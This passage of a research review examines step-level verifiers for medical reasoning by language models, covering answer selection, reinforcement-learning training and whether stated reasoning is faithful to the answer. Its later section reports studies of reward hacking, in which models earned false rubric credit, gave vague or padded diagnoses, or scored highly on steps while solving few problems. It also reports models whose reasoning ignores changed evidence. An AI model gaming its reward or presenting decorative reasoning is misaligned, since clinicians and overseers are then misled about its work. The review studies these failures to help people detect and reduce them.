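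*RAudit* (2026), another method for checking reasoning without known answers, has a similar limit. Some models wrote well-organised derivations that led consistently to the same biased conclusions. The paper concludes that checking the process can reveal a mismatch between a derivation and its conclusion, but can't correct a derivation that is biased throughout.

Apparent support can also make a false claim more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether the sources the model cited supported its answers. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians switched 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was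 wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting source but only 35% of the time with one.

The physicians themselves rated the sources, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The citations therefore may not account for the whole fall from 92% to 35%. The fall is still a reason not to present "supported" to doctors as if it meant "true".

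### What experts leave unsaid

Experienced doctors often don't state the support for their reasoning steps either. *Expertise in clinical pathology* describes how medical students reason in long chains of small steps. With practice, they skip the intermediate concepts and connect a symptom directly to a diagnosis. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reviews studies in which experts and students followed much the same process, forming hypotheses early and then testing them. The experts knew more, so their hypotheses were better.

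An expert might write "bypass surgery, no fruit, bleeding gums: scurvy" without mentioning vitamin C. A strict audit could flag this excellent diagnosis for the missing step, yet pass a student's longer, weaker explanation. The number of unsupported steps in a chain therefore depends partly on how much the writer chose to spell out.

This is a good reason not to treat every unstated link as an error, but it excuses only some omissions. The expert in this example left out general medical knowledge, which a verifier can look up, but expertise can't supply a patient's AFP result. A verifier could reasonably require a source in the notes for every statement about the patient and be more lenient about how the chain connects those statements.

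Experts also spell out more when they need to. According to *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning*, they rely mainly on recognising patterns but turn to explicit analysis when a case is unfamiliar, ambiguous or especially complex. Doctors are also most likely to want a second opinion from a model in such cases. *‘Tell me what you know’* cites research in which experienced participants broke their compressed knowledge into its parts when they had to explain clinical concepts.

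A user can ask a model to explain a step, but the explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* warns against treating a model's stated reasoning as the cause of its answer. To test whether it is the cause, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the output changes.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small or older models on exam questions edited to change the patient's age or sex, negate a finding or reverse a word such as "mild" or "acute". In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning chain did not mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same.

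That figure alone doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A chain may also not need to mention a changed age. An example from Xu and colleagues is harder to excuse. They changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, and Llama 3.1 8B still explained how to treat the acute form.

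## What step scores add when choosing answers and training models

Step scores could help to pick out right answers even if the steps played no part in producing those answers. Most studies of clinical verifiers test whether the scores help in this way. The natural comparison is majority voting, which already improves on a single answer by several points.

Suppose a model writes five chains about a breathless patient. Three conclude that he has pneumonia, and two that he has a clot in the lung. Three invented verifiers score the chains differently:

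| | Pneumonia chains | Clot chains | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50 | Pneumonia | Clot | Clot (1.10 to 0.75) |
| Verifier B | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.20 | Pneumonia | Clot | Pneumonia (1.65 to 1.10) |
| Verifier C | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.60 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Clot (1.25 to 0.90) |

With verifier B, a single high score determines the best-of-N answer, but in weighted voting it can't outweigh three chains with fairly good scores, so a mistaken high score doesn't change the result. However, weighted voting overturns a 3–2 majority only if the minority's average score is more than 1.5 times the majority's, so a verifier whose scores differ only slightly between chains changes few answers.

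### Two tests with 64 chains

Yun and colleagues had small models write 64 chains for each of the 1,273 MedQA test questions and used Med-PRM to choose among the answers. The *MedPRMBench* researchers ran much the same test with their own trained verifier, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Accuracy on MedQA, in percent:

| Model writing the chains | Verifier | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
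|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Med-PRM | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| | *MedPRMBench* | 75.1 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Meerkat-8B | Med-PRM | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| | *MedPRMBench* | 75.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| UltraMedical-8B | Med-PRM | 75.6 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| | *MedPRMBench* | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |

In Yun and colleagues' test, a single chain from Llama was right 68.8% of the time. Voting added 6.1 points, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores added another 3.4 points, or about 43 questions. Meerkat's 80.35% was the first MedQA result above 80% for models of this size. These are small models from 2025, though, and o4-mini got 94% in the same study without a verifier, so step scores have less room to help a stronger model on this exam.

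The *MedPRMBench* verifier helped much less. On MedQA and MedMCQA combined, weighted voting scored 0.24 to 1.10 points higher than majority voting, and only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Best-of-N scored lower than majority voting in five of the six comparisons.

### Why the results differ

For Meerkat, best-of-N was almost ten points more accurate with one verifier than with the other. Majority voting gave nearly the same accuracy in both studies for Llama and Meerkat, so the chains were probably of similar quality and the difference comes mostly from the verifiers.

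The verifiers learned from different labels. Med-PRM's labelling judge was given the right answer and had to fail any explanation that did not match it, which teaches a verifier to recognise chains that lead to the right option. *MedPRMBench*'s labels mark inserted errors, many of which leave the answer unchanged. Its verifier also makes little use of the question, so it can't tell which diagnosis fits the patient. Med-PRM also uses retrieved documents when scoring, and it trained on mistakes that a model had made naturally.

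Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two systems, but a comparison by Yun and colleagues suggests that the labels matter a great deal. They scored the same Llama chains with verifiers trained on rollout labels. Majority voting averaged 70.0% over seven benchmarks. Best-of-N with those verifiers did worse, while weighted voting did slightly better (70.6% and 71.0%). *MedPRMBench* also reports a small gain from weighting and a loss from choosing the top-scored answer.

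Accuracy in judging steps does not explain the difference. Med-PRM did far worse than the *MedPRMBench* verifier on that benchmark's own step labels, yet it was the better guide for choosing answers. The step test put Med-PRM at a disadvantage, but a high score for judging steps evidently does not guarantee much better answers.

Best-of-N is fragile because a single wrong chain with the top score decides the answer. If 20 of 64 chains are wrong and each independently has a 2% chance of outscoring every right chain, at least one will do so 33% of the time. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) proposes a compromise, which is to draw many subsets of the chains, take the top-scoring chain from each and vote among those. This method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups.

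Free-text diagnoses are a partial exception, because voting works badly when the same disease can have several names. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yun and colleagues got 57.5% with best-of-N, 53.3% with weighted voting and 49.2% with majority voting. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 cases, so the gap between best-of-N and majority voting would be about ten cases.

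### Scoring whole chains instead

Another easy alternative is a verifier trained only on whether final answers are right, but neither medical study included one. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier on 14 subjects and on specialised exams that included MedQA. Two scored whole chains and two scored individual steps. In each pair, one gave only scores and the other wrote an analysis first.

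Among verifiers that gave only scores, those that scored each step beat those that scored the whole chain in mathematics, where humans had labelled the steps. Across the 14 subjects, the two kinds did about equally well. The best verifier overall wrote an analysis and then judged the whole chain, while the one that analysed each step in writing was not competitive.

Lee and colleagues blame noisy automatic labels and long chains. If a verifier has an independent 97% chance of passing each sound step, it will pass every step of a sound ten-step chain 74% of the time, but only 40% of the time for a thirty-step chain. A chain also fails if it contains a mistake that is later corrected. Their result is consistent with that of Med-TIV, which gives one verdict per chain and beat Med-PRM with an eighth as many chains.

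### Training on the verifier's preferred answer

Choosing among 64 chains leaves the model as it was, so the next patient needs another 64. Training could make the improvement permanent. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, tried this with Med-PRM on test questions whose answers the model never sees:

1. The model writes several chains, and Med-PRM scores every step. A chain's score *S* is its lowest step score.
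2. A program converts each score to a weight, *w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*S* − β))), where β sets the midpoint and α the steepness. With α = 10 and β = 0.5, for instance, a chain at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.98 and one at 0.2 gets 0.05.
3. The program adds up the weights behind each answer. The answer with the largest total becomes the pseudo-answer, which stands in for the unknown right one.
4. Each chain earns a reward of 1 if it reached the pseudo-answer and 0 otherwise, and the model learns from these rewards.

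The step scores only help pick the pseudo-answer, so a chain that reaches that answer through a false step gets the same reward as a sound chain.

The baseline for this method, test-time reinforcement learning, picks the pseudo-answer by majority vote. Accuracy in percent, starting from Llama 3.1 8B:

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, majority voting | 68.3 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
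| No training, best-of-N with Med-PRM | 71.4 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| Training on the majority's answer | 69.8 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| MAPLE, majority voting | 68.3 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
| MAPLE, best-of-N with Med-PRM | 73.0 | 66.0 | 83.0 |

The best results still use Med-PRM after training to choose among up to 64 chains. Compared with using Med-PRM the same way on the untrained model, MAPLE gained 1.6 points on MedQA and 3 and 4 points on the other two tests. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with tests of only 126 questions for MedQA and 100 for each of the others, so these gains amount to about two, three and four questions and could easily be chance. With plain voting, which better shows what the model itself has learned, MAPLE made no difference on MedQA and gained 3 and 4 points on the other tests.

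Fan and colleagues also trained and tested on the same questions, so their results do not show whether the model would do better with new patients.

### Directing the penalty to the step that failed

Jung and colleagues used step verdicts more directly. They had noticed that models answered questions about medical images incorrectly more often when their first invalid step came early. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't single out that step because it gives every token in a chain the same advantage *A*.

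In their method, GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the steps count towards the chain's total reward, along with scores for the answer and for a reasonable length. If the final answer is right, every token gets the ordinary advantage. If it is wrong, a valid step gets +|*A*|, and an invalid step *k* in a chain of *K* steps gets

−exp(1 − (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1)) × |*A*|

In a five-step chain with |*A*| = 1, an invalid first step gets −2.72, an invalid third step −1.65 and an invalid last step −1. Training therefore penalizes the earliest mistakes most, and the model still learns from the valid steps in a failed chain.

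The rule for judging answers during training looks weak. It combines overlap in wording with similarity in meaning and accepts any answer with a combined score above 0.6. If the right answer is "left lower lobe" and the model writes "right lower lobe", two of the three words match, which adds 0.33 to the score. The answer then passes if its similarity score is above 0.54, which is likely for such close phrases. The chain would then count as a success in training, and the mistaken step would not be penalised.

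Jung and colleagues trained four models with about 13,000 examples. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent:

| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With step penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27.6 | 29.7 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.1 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The step penalties produced a small gain in all four models, from 0.4 to 1.1 points. However, on VQA-RAD, one of the eight benchmarks, three of the models did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

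Training with step penalties changed the steps more than the answers. The share of chains whose first error came early fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, although ordinary reinforcement learning also achieved most of this drop. Among chains that went wrong in their first fifth, the share of later steps that were also invalid fell from 65.0% before training to 43.4% with step penalties and 58.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are based on GPT-5-mini's own verdicts, and other judges found a smaller improvement in early errors.

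### Learning to please the verifier

Rewarding only the final result can also encourage shortcuts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small model in simulated clinics where it had to ask for findings before acting. When the reward was based on the outcome minus a penalty for its questions, the model often acted after a single question. In the diagnosis task, extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results across three training runs. In a dosing task, too much credit led the model to ask needless questions. The diagnosis test had only two high-risk cases, so it provides little evidence about emergencies.

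The simulator knows the patient's hidden condition, so it can work out exactly how informative a question was. A learned verifier can't do this, and a model in training may find its mistakes. The clearest measurements in medicine and science come from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded answers for meeting written criteria, as judged by one model, and had three stronger models check the same criteria. Their measure was the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three stronger judges rejected:

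| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting figures are high partly because new credits include the verifier's random mistakes, so the rise from those figures is better evidence of gaming than the figures themselves. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, also peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

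About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several parts. For example, if a criterion required an answer to recommend stopping a drug and checking the kidneys, the verifier might credit an answer that recommended only one. In other cases, the verifier treated an unstated point as stated or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A step verifier could make the same mistakes, but these criteria applied to whole answers.

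Other medical papers describe such behaviour without reporting how often it occurred. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that appended rare diseases to every case and gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. Its remedy includes penalising a diagnosis that matches most of a set of known wrong alternatives. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model that, early in training, repeated empathetic statements containing little information because its reward depended partly on empathy.

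None of these studies measures how much a model learns to fool a step-level verifier in medicine or science. The closest evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who found a smaller improvement when they used other judges. The effect can be extreme in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami (2026) trained models that earned step scores above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems.

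In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) limit the risk in mathematics by using step scores only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. Otherwise they judge the samples against the known answer. This restricts the verifier to the hardest questions, where they also found its scores least reliable.

### Better answers and sounder reasoning

Most of the evidence on step scores concerns whether they raise accuracy, which is a separate question from whether they make reasoning sounder. Neither Yun and colleagues nor the *MedPRMBench* researchers had physicians compare the chains their verifiers chose with those they rejected. Training studies that do score the reasoning often use the same judge or criteria that supplied the reward. This was the case in FaithMed, where Zhang and colleagues raised both accuracy and checklist scores.

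The two can also move in opposite directions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who were not given the written criteria preferred the model from before training, even when the stronger verifier was used for training. The trained model covered more of the required points but was less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

The physician comparison in *MedGuideX* has a better design because it controlled for whether the final answers were correct, so physicians were not simply rewarding the right diagnosis. Researchers could test a step verifier the same way by taking two chains that reach the same answer, one scored high and one scored low, and asking physicians who can't see the scores to find the errors in each. A hospital would need this result even if it used weighted voting, because voting only selects an answer, and someone still has to decide which of the chains behind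 it the doctor should read.
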